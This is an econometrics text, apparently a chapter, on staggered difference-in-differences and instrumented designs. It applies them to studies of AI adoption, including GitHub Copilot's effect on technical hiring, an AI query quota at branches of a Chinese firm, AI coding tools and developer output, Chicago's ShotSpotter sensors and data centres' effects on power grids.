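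Of these two explanations, expected growth would make a difference-in-differences estimate too high. Permanently low productivity would not bias it, but if firms adopted during a temporary slump, the estimate would include their recovery. The scores are yearly, so they can't show whether a change in a firm's prospects came just before adoption or at the same time.

An evaluator can learn a lot by asking who chose the treatment date, when they chose it and what they knew. If a firm signed the licence in January and staff started using the tool in July, a contract that arrived unexpectedly in July can't have influenced the date, but it could have if the sales team was already negotiating it in January. The answers can differ between firms in the same study.

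### Shared shocks with different responses

If adopters were on a different trend, an evaluator can keep the staggered design and replace parallel trends with another assumption. Callaway and Tsyawo (2023), in *Treatment Effects in Staggered Adoption Designs with Non-Parallel Trends*, allow units to respond differently to shared shocks:

$$Y_{it}(\infty) = \mu_i + \lambda_t + \eta_i F_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

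Here $F_t$ is a shock that reaches every unit, such as a boom in demand for software, and $\eta_i$ is the strength of unit $i$'s response. If early adopters respond more strongly than others, the parallel trends assumption fails. But staggered treatment dates leave more than one untreated group, and the differences between those groups show how the shock in one period compares with the shock in the next.

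In this invented example, the first cohort adopts a tool in 2024:

| Firms | Change in orders, 2022 to 2023 | Change in orders, 2023 to 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never adopt | 1 | 2 |
| Adopt in 2026 | 2 | 5 |
| Adopt in 2024 | 3 | 10 |

For the two untreated groups, the second change is 3 times the first, minus 1. This rule predicts that the 2024 adopters would have changed by 3 × 3 − 1 = 8 without the tool. They actually changed by 10, so the effect is 2. An ordinary comparison with firms that never adopt would put the effect at 8.

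The method assumes that there are few shared shocks, here only one, and that each group's response to them stays the same over time. The untreated groups must also respond differently from each other. If their responses are nearly the same, a little noise can change the estimate a lot. If noise had made the 2026 adopters' first change 1.5 instead of 2, the predicted change would be 14 and the estimated effect −4. The model also can't remove the effect of a contract that only one firm wins, because that isn't a shared shock.

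### A covariate that tracks the confounder

Freyaldenhoven, Hansen and Shapiro (2019), in *Pre-Event Trends in the Panel Event-Study Design*, use a second variable that responds to the confounder but not to the treatment. Suppose rising demand leads firms to adopt an AI tool for their back office. Customer enquiries also rise with demand, but the tool doesn't affect them. The table gives the gaps between adopters and non-adopters:

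| | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orders | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Enquiries | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Before adoption, the gap in orders grew by 2 when the gap in enquiries grew by 1. At adoption, the gap in enquiries again grew by 1, but the gap in orders grew by 3, so demand accounts for 2 of the 3 extra orders and the tool for the other 1.

This method requires demand to affect orders and enquiries in the same proportion before and after adoption, and requires the tool to have no effect on enquiries. If the tool included a chatbot that raised enquiries by 0.5, the calculation would attribute 3 orders to demand and find no effect. Controlling only for earlier enquiries would not be enough. Ghanem and colleagues show that trends can then be parallel before treatment and diverge afterwards. The confounder must also move before adoption, because the evaluator estimates the ratio of 2 to 1 from that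 movement. If a contract arrives in the month of adoption, neither orders nor enquiries have moved beforehand, so the evaluator cannot estimate the ratio.

### Comparing only firms that eventually adopt

Firms that never adopt AI may differ from adopters in ways that affect their growth. In 2025, Yu and colleagues found no sign of current AI use at 55 per cent of the energy companies in their sample, but they found signs of it at every software company. To compare software companies that use AI with never-adopters, a researcher would have to draw the never-adopters from other industries.

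Comparing early adopters with later ones avoids the bias that arises when adopters and never-adopters would have changed differently anyway, as long as the order of adoption, like the order of a city's rebuilding list, is unrelated to how outcomes would have changed without treatment. If eventual adopters would have gained 3 orders a year without the tool and never-adopters 1, a useless tool has an apparent effect of 2 when adopters are compared with never-adopters and 0 when they are compared with later adopters. *The role of parallel trends in event study settings* (2020) explains that comparing with later adopters also requires parallel trends for some cohorts in periods before their own treatment, which is at least partly testable.

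If firms adopt AI when they win a contract, comparing early adopters with later ones doesn't separate the effect of AI from the effect of the contract, because the later adopters haven't won theirs yet. More generally, if firms adopt when their prospects change, the evaluator needs variation in adoption dates that is unrelated to those prospects, such as from an instrument or a randomised order.

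## AI adoption by firms: the GitHub Copilot study

GitHub Copilot is an AI assistant that writes and explains code inside a programmer's editor. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, began selling a version for companies in January 2023, and firms chose when to buy it. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, estimated how it changed the hiring of technical staff. They first used the dates when firms adopted it, and then dates that firms had set before the product existed.

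The study covers 5,414 private companies based in the Americas and Europe, with 8,284 employees on average. All already paid for GitHub Enterprise, the platform on which companies store and review their code. GitHub's records show when each firm first bought a Copilot licence. The hiring data come from Revelio Labs, which compiles job histories from online profiles, mainly on LinkedIn. The monthly data run from January 2021 to June 2025, by which time 62 per cent of the firms had adopted Copilot. One author, Dillon, works at Microsoft Research, which is part of the company that sells Copilot.

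### What the ordinary designs find

One ordinary design is an event study centred on the month in which each firm adopted Copilot. The other compares eventual adopters with firms that had not adopted by June 2025, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The table gives the estimated effects, with standard errors in brackets:

| Design | Technical hiring | Technical headcount |
| --- | --- | --- |
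| Centred on each firm's adoption | −5.1% (0.9) | +1.8% (0.4) |
| Adopters and non-adopters around ChatGPT's release | −10.1% (1.4) | +6.7% (0.7) |

All four estimates are precise, but a reader would conclude that AI reduces employment from the hiring results alone and that it increases employment from the headcount results alone.

An earlier hiring boom explains the opposite signs. Technical hiring surged in 2021 and began to fall in March 2022, ten months before Copilot went on sale. Firms that later adopted Copilot hired more than the others during the boom and cut back more sharply afterwards. In this invented example the tool has no effect, and the two groups start with equal headcounts and lose staff at the same rate:

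| Adopters minus non-adopters | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hires during the period | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Headcount at the end of the period | 30 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The average gap in hires falls from 20 before adoption to 0 afterwards, an estimated effect of −20. The average gap in headcount rises from 46.7 to 60, an estimated effect of +13.3. Adopters' hiring returned to normal after the boom, but they kept the people they had hired, which raised their headcount permanently.

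Measured from event time −1, the points for hires are 20, 10, 0, −10 and −10, and the points for headcount are −30, −10, 0, 0 and 0. In Raymond and Dillon's plots, hiring also slopes down and headcount slopes up before adoption. The pre-trend check worked as a warning here because the boom had begun well before most firms adopted and the data covered that period.

Adjusting for industry and size did not solve the problem. When Raymond and Dillon gave each industry and each size group its own monthly constants, the hiring estimate shrank from −5.1 to −2.9 per cent but remained more than three standard errors from zero. In slides from July 2026, based on a slightly different sample, they had reported an ordinary hiring estimate of −0.2 per cent, which became +1.8 per cent with similar adjustments.

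If ChatGPT's release is used as a common treatment date, firms no longer choose the date, but they still choose whether to adopt. This approach also counts a firm that bought Copilot in 2025 as treated from late 2022. With pre-trends like these, a newer estimator would not fix either design.

### Contract reviews as an instrument

Programmers in large firms usually need approval from legal, security and purchasing staff to install new software, and getting those staff together for a single product takes time. They already meet about once a year to review the firm's GitHub contract, so buying Copilot is easier then. Before Copilot existed, the share of firms that added ordinary GitHub licences rose from about 10 to 40 per cent in the two months around a review.

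Raymond and Dillon took the date of each firm's first review after the launch from the schedule as it stood in December 2022. They ignored later reviews because adopting Copilot could have changed their dates. Firms due for review later serve as comparisons until their own review.

The review date is an instrument, meaning something that shifts treatment but affects the outcome only through treatment. Instrumented difference-in-differences uses it in three steps:

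1. Estimate the effect of reaching a review on the share of firms that have adopted. This is the first stage.
2. Estimate the effect of reaching a review on hiring. This is the reduced form.
3. Divide the reduced form by the first stage.

The reduced form is also an intention-to-treat effect. It measures how hiring changes when firms get a convenient opportunity to buy the tool, whether or not they buy it. Steps 1 and 2 are ordinary staggered designs in which the review is the treatment, so the reduced form needs only parallel trends and no anticipation in hiring.

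Suppose that, a year after their review, 20 of every 100 firms have adopted because of it (compliers), 40 would have adopted by then anyway (always-takers) and 40 still haven't (never-takers). If the tool cuts a firm's hiring by 30 per cent, the review lowers average hiring by 20 per cent of 30, or 6 per cent. Dividing 6 by 0.2 recovers the 30 per cent effect on compliers.

Write $R$ for the month of a firm's review and $D_t = 1$ if it has adopted by month $t$. Let $D_t(r)$ be its adoption status if its review is in month $r$, and $D_t(\infty)$ its status without a review. For firms reviewed in month $r$, the ratio is

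$$\theta_{r,t} = \frac{E[Y_t - Y_{r-1} \mid R=r] - E[Y_t - Y_{r-1} \mid R>t]}{E[D_t - D_{r-1} \mid R=r] - E[D_t - D_{r-1} \mid R>t]}$$

Miyaji (2024), in *Instrumented Difference-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, gives the assumptions under which this ratio equals the average effect on compliers:

$$\theta_{r,t} = E[Y_t(1) - Y_t(0) \mid R=r,\ D_t(r) > D_t(\infty)]$$

Here $Y$ stands for hiring.

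Many researchers run a single instrumental-variable regression with unit and period constants instead. In a companion paper, *Two-way fixed effects instrumental variable regressions in staggered DID-IV designs* (2024), Miyaji found that this regression can put negative weights on some effects if the instrument's influence on treatment or on the outcome changes over time. The influence of reviews on Copilot adoption grows for at least a year, so Raymond and Dillon use imputation to estimate the effects of reviews on adoption and on the outcome separately.

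### How large and how certain the effect is

Reaching a review raised adoption by 8.6 percentage points after six months and 19.3 points after twelve. Technical hiring began to fall about five months after the review. The table gives the results after a year, with effects on hiring in log points:

| Data | First stage | Reduced form (standard error) | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly, month 12 | 19.3 points | −0.079 (0.038) | −0.41 |
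| Quarterly, quarter 4 | 21.5 points | −0.073 (0.051) | −0.340 |

The reduced-form estimate of −0.079 log points is a fall of 7.6 per cent. The ratios correspond to falls of about 34 per cent in the monthly data and 29 per cent in the quarterly data. On the quarterly figures, an average firm with 55 technical hires a quarter would make about 51 after a review, or 39 if it is a complier.

The 29 per cent figure is the main result in the abstract. Its 95 per cent interval runs from −0.948 to 0.088 log points, or from a fall of 61 per cent to a rise of 9 per cent, so it includes zero.

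A weak first stage can make a ratio's interval wide, because small errors in the instrument's effect on treatment cause large changes in the ratio when that effect is close to zero. The quarterly first stage has an F-statistic of 30.7, above the threshold of 23.1 that Raymond and Dillon use, so a weak first stage isn't the main problem here.

The uncertainty comes mostly from the reduced form. If reviews had no effect on hiring, the ratio would be zero whatever the first stage was, so dividing by the first stage adds no evidence that the tool matters. The monthly reduced form is 2.1 standard errors from zero, and the quarterly one is 1.4. Of the 13 monthly estimates from the review month to month 12, only the last two differ from zero at the 5 per cent level. In their July slides, Raymond and Dillon reported a monthly reduced form of −0.087 and a ratio of −36 per cent, with an interval from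 −65 to −3 per cent. Modest revisions changed the result from clearly negative to borderline.

The interval also contains both ordinary hiring estimates, −5.1 and −10.1 per cent, so the instrumented estimate doesn't rule them out. Their pre-trends are still the reason to distrust them.

Reviews had no detectable effect on the number of staff leaving (0.029, standard error 0.041) or on technical headcount (−0.016, standard error 0.018). The headcount result is weak evidence on whether hiring fell. The average firm hires 17.7 technical workers a month, so a 7.6 per cent fall in hiring would remove about 16 hires over a year, or 2 per cent of its 823 technical staff. An effect that small is hard to tell from zero with a standard error of 0.018.

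### What the ratio assumes

| Assumption | What it requires here | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | Reviews increase adoption | Firms buy the tool as soon as they want it |
| Parallel trends in hiring | Without reviews, hiring would have changed equally at firms with early and late dates | Firms with early dates react more strongly to a slump |
| Parallel trends in adoption | Without reviews, adoption would have risen equally at these firms | Firms with early dates are keener on AI |
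| No anticipation | An approaching review doesn't change when firms hire or buy the tool | A firm postpones its purchase until the review |
| Monotonicity | A review never delays adoption | The reviewers reject a tool that a manager would have bought separately |
| Exclusion | A review affects hiring only through Copilot | The review coincides with the annual budget |
| No carry-over | Hiring depends on whether a firm has the tool now, not on how long it has had it | Programmers take months to learn the tool |

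The spillover assumption from the ordinary design also remains. Miyaji notes that an evaluator can run pre-trend tests for both hiring and adoption and check that the estimated first stage is never negative, as monotonicity implies. The evaluator can't test the other assumptions directly and has to argue for them from knowledge of the setting.

Monotonicity matters because the effects on firms that adopt later as a result of the review enter the ratio with the wrong sign. Suppose the review leads 25 of 100 firms to adopt and stops 5 others, and the tool cuts hiring by 20 per cent in the 25 firms and by 60 per cent in the 5. Average hiring then changes by −5 + 3 = −2 per cent and the first stage is 20 points, so the ratio is −10 per cent, which is smaller in size than the effect on either group.

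The assumption of no carry-over is the hardest to believe for a tool that people learn to use. Suppose each month with the tool lowers a firm's hiring by a further 2 per cent, and the review leads 40 of 100 firms to adopt immediately. Without the review, 20 of those firms would have adopted after six months and the other 20 would not have adopted within a year.

After a year, the review has lowered hiring by 24 per cent at the 20 firms that would not otherwise have adopted, and by 24 − 12 = 12 per cent at those that adopted six months early. The average reduction across all 100 firms is 4.8 + 2.4 = 7.2 per cent. The first stage is only 20 points, because the early adopters would have had the tool by then anyway. Dividing 7.2 per cent by 0.20 gives 36 per cent, although a year of use lowers hiring by only 24 per cent.

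Copilot probably had many such early adopters. About 4 per cent of the remaining non-adopters bought it each month without a review. At that rate, 39 per cent of firms would adopt within a year even if none were reviewed, and a review probably brought some of these purchases forward. If the effect grows with use, the estimate of 29 per cent is therefore too large. The reduced form doesn't have this problem, because it requires no assumption about how long firms have used the tool.

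The ratios for the four quarters after a review are −0.365, −0.467, −0.391 and −0.340, which looks like a constant effect. Raymond and Dillon note that the intervals are too wide to distinguish a constant effect from one that grows, and that separating the two would take additional instruments. *Dynamic LATEs with a Static Instrument* (2023) instead assumes that a unit's initial response to treatment is the same whether it starts early or late. That would be a strong assumption for Copilot, which improved considerably during the study.

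### Why adoption rises before the review

In the first-stage plot, adoption already rises in the year before the review. This would normally suggest anticipation, but Raymond and Dillon say the rise could also occur because no firm could buy Copilot before January 2023. For reviews in 2023, almost all observations from twelve months earlier fall in 2022, when adoption was zero, while most observations from two months earlier fall in 2023, when always-takers had begun to buy.

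The test for anticipation uses the monthly adoption rate, or hazard, in the months after the launch. This rate is the share of firms without Copilot at the start of a month that buy it during that month. The total share of adopters rises even when the monthly rate is constant. At 4 per cent a month, the total reaches 12 per cent after three months and 22 per cent after six. A rising monthly rate before the review would mean that firms were hurrying to buy, and a falling rate would mean that they were waiting.

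The rate stayed flat at about 4 per cent until the review month, when it jumped. It was equally flat before the review in a model that also allows for the number of months since the launch. This makes a last-minute rush or pause unlikely, but it doesn't rule out that firms were less willing to buy in every month before their review than they would have been without one.

The launch date may not explain the whole slope either. The first-stage regression has a constant for each calendar month, which should remove any rise common to all the firms awaiting review. A slope can remain if firms close to their review were adopting faster than the others in the same month, and differences too small to notice in the monthly rates could add up over a year. If firms with early dates would have adopted faster anyway, the first stage is too large and the ratio is too small.

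### Firms with early and late reviews

Raymond and Dillon compared firms reviewed between January and June 2023 with those reviewed later. The table gives differences in standard deviations, beside the same differences between adopters and non-adopters:

| Before the launch | Adopters minus non-adopters | Early minus late reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Headcount (log) | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Software engineers' share of staff | 0.42 | 0.02 |
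| Junior share of staff | −0.35 | 0.02 |
| Hiring rate | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| Growth in technical headcount during 2022 | 0.21 | −0.06 |

The order of the review dates is much closer to random than the order of the adoption dates, except that firms with early reviews are larger. GitHub's sales staff earn commission on contract value, so they approached the largest customers early in the year, and the annual reviews stayed in those months.

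The size gap would bias the estimate if large and small firms reacted differently to the slump in technical hiring. So Raymond and Dillon gave each third of firms by size its own constant for each quarter, and then did the same for industry groups. The quarterly effect on hiring stayed between −0.072 and −0.077. Each third still covers a wide range of sizes, so the early firms may be larger than the others within it.

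The pre-trend tests for the five main monthly outcomes gave these p-values:

| Outcome | p-value |
| --- | --- |
| Number of technical hires (log) | 0.849 |
| Any technical hire | 0.244 |
| Number of departures (log) | 0.120 |
| Any departure | 0.014 |
| Technical headcount (log) | 0.289 |

The parallel-trends test fails for whether a firm had any technical staff leave. If the five tests were independent and all trends were parallel, the chance of at least one p-value this low would be about 7 per cent. The failure seems to come from a single month, eleven months before the review, when the coefficient is 0.016. The other coefficients are all within 0.010 of zero, so the plot shows one unusual month rather than a sustained drift. The failure affects the finding about departures but not the one about hiring.

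The failed pre-trend test for how long job adverts stay open is more worrying (p = 0.011). That time was rising steadily in the four quarters before the review. Raymond and Dillon argue that firms wanted fewer staff, rather than taking longer to find them, because the time didn't change after the review. Given the earlier rise, the data can't support that argument well.

The p-value of 0.849 for hiring is reassuring only if the test could have detected a drift large enough to matter. The last coefficient before the review is 0.012 with a standard error of 0.023, so its 95% confidence interval extends down to −0.033. For a typical firm, this coefficient measures the change over roughly 20 months, while the estimated effect at month 12, measured from the average of all earlier months, covers roughly 27. The coefficients show no decline, but a steady decline at the lower edge of the interval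 would produce an apparent effect of about −0.045, a little over half of the estimated −0.079.

### Placebo dates and placebo outcomes

A placebo test repeats the analysis where the true effect should be zero. The researcher can replace the treatment date with one on which nothing relevant happened, or the outcome with one the treatment can't affect. *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) describes the second kind as a check on whether the method gives an estimate close to zero when it should, allowing for statistical noise. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024) adds that placebo tests are more powerful and more credible with several periods of pre-treatment data.

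As a placebo test, Raymond and Dillon moved every review date back a year, to before Copilot went on sale. If firms cut hiring at every contract review because they also set budgets then, the cut should appear in 2022 too. They found no significant effect on technical hiring or departures.

However, the test covers only the two quarters after a review, because Copilot itself would affect data from 2023. In the second quarter, the placebo estimate for hiring is −0.033 (standard error 0.028) and the real estimate is −0.050 (0.031). These estimates are too imprecise to tell apart, and the largest real effects come in the third and fourth quarters, which the placebo test can't cover. Raymond and Dillon reply that a budget cut would show up soon after the review, not gradually over a year, which is a reasonable argument but not one based on the placebo estimates.

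As a placebo test, the study also estimated the effect of reviews on hiring accountants, whom 98 per cent of the firms employ. Accountants don't use Copilot, but a company-wide hiring freeze or the purchase of general office AI would affect them. Four quarters after a review, accountant hiring was 0.035 log points higher, which is not significantly different from zero.

In the July slides, the estimate for accountants is almost identical, at 0.034, with a standard error of 0.043, so its confidence interval just excludes a fall as large as the 0.073 for technical staff. But accountant hiring failed its pre-trend test (p = 0.04). Financial analyst hiring passed (p = 0.68). The estimate for financial analysts is 0.003 with the same standard error, so its interval includes a fall of 0.073.

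Data on accountants can't reveal a hiring freeze limited to technical staff, so Raymond and Dillon compared technical jobs with one another. They used a language model to score how much of each job consisted of coding, based on descriptions of jobs that began before the launch. A year after the review, junior hiring had fallen by 0.071 log points more (standard error 0.024) in roles that scored one standard deviation higher. There was no such pattern for experienced staff.

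The comparison between roles is stronger evidence than the overall hiring estimate. A freeze on all technical hiring at the time of the review would reduce hiring in every role, so the comparison would remove its effect. Another change at the review could explain the result only if it reduced junior coding jobs in particular.

### Whom the estimate describes

The ratio applies to compliers, the firms that had Copilot a year after their review but would not yet have bought it without the review. They make up about a fifth of the firms. Always-takers, which bought Copilot without needing a review, may have had more to gain from it and may have changed their hiring differently.

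*Doubly Robust Instrumented Difference-in-Differences* (Raaschou-Pedersen, 2026) shows that if adoption is permanent and no comparison unit adopts, the ratio is a weighted average of effects on all the units in the cohort that have adopted so far. The Copilot study doesn't meet the second condition, because firms could buy Copilot before their review.

The distinction matters for anyone who wants to know how much of the slump in technical hiring AI caused. Average hiring fell from 55.3 technical workers per firm per quarter in 2022 to 39.2 in 2024, a drop of 16.1. Raymond and Dillon calculated Copilot's share in three ways:

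| Which firms the effect applies to | Lost hires per firm per quarter | Share of the drop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All firms, using the reduced form | 1.7 | 10% |
| Compliers only, using the ratio | 3 | 19% |
| All adopters, using the ratio | 8.1 | 51% |

The 51 per cent requires always-takers to respond exactly as compliers do, which nothing in the design can show.

The estimates also give every firm equal weight, so they describe the average firm, not the average worker. The estimated effect on the number of hires uses only months or quarters in which a firm hired someone. All the firms were established GitHub customers, and a start-up might use cheaper software development to expand and hire more. From 2023 to mid-2025, Copilot mostly completed lines of code and answered questions. Agents that carry out whole programming tasks could have different effects.

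The study also does not measure total employment. If firms awaiting review hired some of the programmers that reviewed firms no longer wanted, hiring rose in the comparison group and the estimated fall is too large. If adopters instead took business from competitors outside the sample, and those competitors then hired fewer programmers, job losses across the whole market would be larger than estimated.

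## AI rollouts across branches and regions

The Copilot study needed dates that firms had fixed before the product existed, because firms that choose when to buy a tool may act on news about their own prospects. When a company introduces a tool branch by branch, or a city installs a system district by district, someone other than the treated unit usually sets the date, but the order isn't necessarily random. If a head office starts with the branches that have just missed their sales targets, and their sales would have recovered anyway, a useless tool will appear to work. Ghanem and colleagues' condition still applies, but the evaluator has to ask what the head office knew about each branch.

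*Generative AI at Work* by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), an early and widely cited study of AI inside a company, followed customer-support staff and found the largest gains among the less experienced. Later studies cover newer tools and companies that require staff to use them.

### A lower quota of AI queries at 42 branches

Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a large medical-device company in China that opened an internal AI assistant to about 5,000 non-production staff on 1 March 2025. By the end of that month only 14.8 per cent had tried it, so from 31 March the company required 200 queries a month and fined people who repeatedly fell short. Many staff submitted queries just to meet the quota. Among those who used the assistant in a given month, 12 per cent submitted exactly 200 queries, and 31 per cent of all queries were repeats or had nothing to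 do with work. Usage logs are therefore a poor measure of adoption when a quota is in force.

In July the head office cut the quota to 100, after branches complained that 200 queries took too much time. It announced the change in a memo, not a formal notice. Some branches treated the memo as a new rule, and others waited for confirmation or never acted on it. The head office chose the policy, but in effect each branch's HR team chose the date:

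| 2025 | July | August | September | October | November | December |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Branches switching to 100 | 19 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Branches still at 200 | 23 | 21 | 18 | 18 | 16 | 15 |

Gong and colleagues compare staff in branches that had switched to a monthly quota of 100 queries with staff in branches still at 200, using employee and month fixed effects. The switch dates match the query logs, where monthly counts clustered near 200 until a branch switched and then moved towards 100. This pattern also suggests that staff in branches that had not yet switched didn't start working to the lower quota early.

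They ran two tests of whether HR teams had chosen dates for reasons related to their branch. A joint test of differences between the 27 branches that switched and the 15 that didn't gives p = 0.49. A model of how soon each branch switched, based on its size and earlier AI use, gives p = 0.67. With so few branches, neither test could detect much. A comparison of two groups this size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations. The observed gaps were smaller but not trivial. For example, before July, 51 per cent of staff used the assistant in the average branch that later switched, against 39 per cent in the others, a gap of about 0.45 standard deviations. Both tests also leave out sales, the outcome for which a biased choice of date would matter most.

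The event-study plots are flat before the switch, but they contain little information. The 19 branches that switched in July have only four earlier months of data. June is the baseline, which leaves points for March, April and May. In March the company had no quota and few people used the assistant, so query counts were low everywhere. Only the April and May points show whether branches responded similarly to the quota of 200. Points more than four months before the switch come from the eight branches that switched later.

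| Outcome per employee per month | Main regression (standard error) | Sun–Abraham estimator (standard error) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All queries | −28.7 (5.8) | −31.4 (6.8) |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 (3.1) | −26.7 (2.8) |
| Other work-related queries | −2.7 (4.6) | −4.7 (5.3) |
| Sales (log) | +0.07 (0.03) | +0.08 (0.03) |

Total queries fell by 30 per cent of the average, and about 90 per cent of the fall came from repeated or off-task queries. This result is convincing despite the short history because the fall came almost entirely from people who had been close to 200 queries in at least one earlier month. They cut their use by about 59 queries a month, while use by everyone else in the same branches barely changed. A local event unrelated to the quota would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

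The 7 per cent rise in sales is less certain because it comes from about 600 sales staff in only eight branches. A bootstrap method designed for small numbers of branches gives a 95 per cent interval from 1 to 14 per cent, and dropping any one branch changes the estimate little. Gong and colleagues also shuffled the switching dates 1,000 times and found that the real estimate was far into the tail of the shuffled estimates. But eight branches allow few distinct shuffles. If four had switched in July and four never had, for example, there would be only 70.

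A steady drift could also produce the whole estimate. If sales in July switchers had been growing 1.4 per cent a month faster than in branches that never switched, the regression would show an effect of 7 per cent, because the average month after July is five months later than the average month before it. The March point would be about −0.04, which could easily be indistinguishable from zero in a plot based on eight branches. When Gong and colleagues give each branch its own linear trend, the estimate is 0.08. This is evidence against a steady drift, but it doesn't rule out a change in July, such as a new manager who both acted on the memo promptly and improved sales.

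The size of the effect is also hard to explain by AI use. In the same data, each repeated or off-task query is associated with 0.025 per cent lower sales. Sales staff cut these queries by 28 a month, which would correspond to a gain of about 0.7 per cent, a tenth of the estimate. The rest would have to come from something not measured by the query counts, such as less last-minute work at the end of the month, or from another difference between the branches.

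### One target, many starting dates

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set engineers the goal of doubling their output within twelve months using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The outcome is the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes that colleagues review before accepting, that each developer wrote per month. The average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

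The company's target applied to everyone from the same date, so there was no comparison group. He and colleagues instead estimate the effect of a developer's first use of Cursor or Claude Code, the two AI coding tools the company supplied. Developers chose when to start, and early adopters had already been writing far more pull requests than their colleagues. The sample has 451 adopters and 113 developers with no recorded use.

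| Method | Coefficient (log points) | Rise in pull requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regression with one constant for all months after the target | +0.354 | 42% |
| Regression with a constant for each month | +0.201 | 22% |
| Callaway–Sant'Anna | +0.162 (not significant) | 18% |
| Imputation | +0.132 (p < 0.10) | 14% |

He and colleagues argue that the last two methods understate an effect that grows with use, because they treat the steep rise of early 2026 as a change over time that affected all developers. But both methods allow the effect to grow, and the older regression tends to understate growing effects, so correcting it should have raised the estimate. The newer methods subtract the rise because developers who hadn't yet adopted AI were also producing more, which is a mistake only if AI caused their increase too.

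The older regression also counts any month without recorded AI use as untreated, even if the developer adopted earlier. A developer who spends a month on design work writes few pull requests and may not open the AI tool, so that month lowers the regression's estimate of their output without AI. Imputation estimates that output only from months before adoption, which may explain part of the drop from 22 to 14 per cent.

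The pre-trend test passes (p = 0.28), but the pre-adoption coefficients in that event study reach 0.12, almost as large as the imputation estimate. The pre-adoption coefficients from imputation are no more than 0.06.

He and colleagues' preferred estimate is a gain of 46 per cent by April 2026, which combines a 12 per cent jump at adoption with a further gain as developers accumulate AI-written code. They acknowledge that causation in the second part could run in either direction, because developers who write more code also accumulate more AI-written code. They conclude that AI raised the company's output by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.09, depending on how much of the shared rise came from AI. The imputation estimates for individual months after adoption imply gains of only 14 to 22 per cent, so the lower figure of 1.5 is uncertain too.

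### Gunshot sensors across Chicago's police districts

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones on streetlights and buildings. Machine-learning software picks out sounds that may be gunfire and locates them, and a human reviewer checks each one before the police send officers. Chicago installed it in 12 of its 22 police districts between January 2017 and May 2018. Topper and Ferrazares (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, asked whether the extra work delayed responses to emergency calls unrelated to gunfire. They found that dispatchers took 22 per cent longer to send an officer to these calls, officers arrived 13 per cent later, and the chance of an arrest fell by 9 per cent.

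The city introduced the sensors after a surge in gun violence in 2016, starting with the most violent districts, which makes a simple comparison between districts unreliable. In the draft that sets out the design, Topper and Ferrazares (2024) use calls from 2016 to 2022 and show no visible trend over the 12 months before the sensors. For the first districts, those 12 months are 2016 itself, so their only pre-treatment data come from the unusual year that prompted the programme. If the surge slowed responses in 2016 and they would have recovered without the sensors, the estimate would understate the delay that the sensors caused.

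Violence rose again in 2020, perhaps more in the districts with sensors, which would bias the estimate the other way. Topper and Ferrazares get similar results when they exclude that year. The estimates also hold under Gardner's imputation method and in a sensitivity analysis based on Rambachan and Roth's.

Two other police programmes started at around the same time as the sensors. Support centres with crime-prediction software opened on average 73 days from the sensors' start date in the same district, and body cameras arrived on average 283 days from it. Controlling for both sets of dates changes the results little, but the effects of two programmes that start about ten weeks apart are hard to separate in monthly data.

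Comparisons within districts are more informative. The delays are largest on the evening and night shifts, when most alerts come in, and the estimated delay in arrival is close to zero on the day shift. Dispatch was 27 per cent slower on days with fewer officers than usual and 14 per cent slower on better-staffed days. Each additional alert in a day is associated with 6 more seconds of dispatch delay. Districts with sensors average six alerts a day, so the alerts would account for about 36 seconds of a total delay of about a minute. The other programmes might explain part of the rest, or a busy day might slow down the next. The 6-second estimate may be too high, because a violent day brings both more alerts and more emergency calls.

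In four districts the first alerts came several months after the official start, so Topper and Ferrazares used the date of the first alerts as the treatment date. An earlier date is usually safer, but the sensors could hardly have delayed officers before producing any alerts. Using the official dates gives similar results.

Connealy, Piza and colleagues (2024), in *Staggered deployment of gunshot detection technology in Chicago, IL*, evaluated the same programme but dated its first phase to a pilot in September 2012, which covered about 3 square miles. They matched the areas with sensors to a synthetic control and found no effect on fatal or non-fatal shootings, although police recovered more guns. Topper and Ferrazares also found no significant change in gun violence. Because the two studies used different start dates, comparison groups and outcome data, their agreement makes the finding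 more credible than either result alone.

Chicago switched off all its ShotSpotter sensors in September 2024. According to the UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*, average response times to the most urgent calls then fell by 4.2 minutes in areas that had had sensors. This is a change over time in those areas alone, and it is more than twice the delay that Topper and Ferrazares attribute to installation. Other changes in policing probably contributed to it. Because every area with sensors lost them at once, only areas that never had them can serve as a comparison. Some council members dispute the method behind a University of Chicago report on the removal, according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026).

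### Power grids near AI data centres

Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian (2026), in *Certificates without Electrons*, use the release dates of large language models as a staggered treatment. An area of the US power grid counts as treated when a company with a data centre there releases a model. They estimate 0.5 to 1 additional power outages a year near the data centres, and hundreds of gigawatt-hours of extra electricity from fossil fuels. In the most affected zone of PJM, a grid operator in the eastern US, wholesale prices rose by up to 25 per cent.

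AI companies chose the release dates and are unlikely to have timed them around local power outages, so the timing is more credible than that of a firm's decision to buy software. Data centre locations are less random, because companies build where land and power suit them, and they may expand a site around the time of a release.

The main difficulty is choosing the treatment date. Companies train a model before they release it, and training uses a lot of power, so the baseline may already include part of the effect. Golden and colleagues could verify training information for only four models and otherwise rely mainly on release dates. If a model was trained at the site that serves its users, the estimated effect of the release is too small. If it was trained elsewhere, the release date is roughly right for the serving site.

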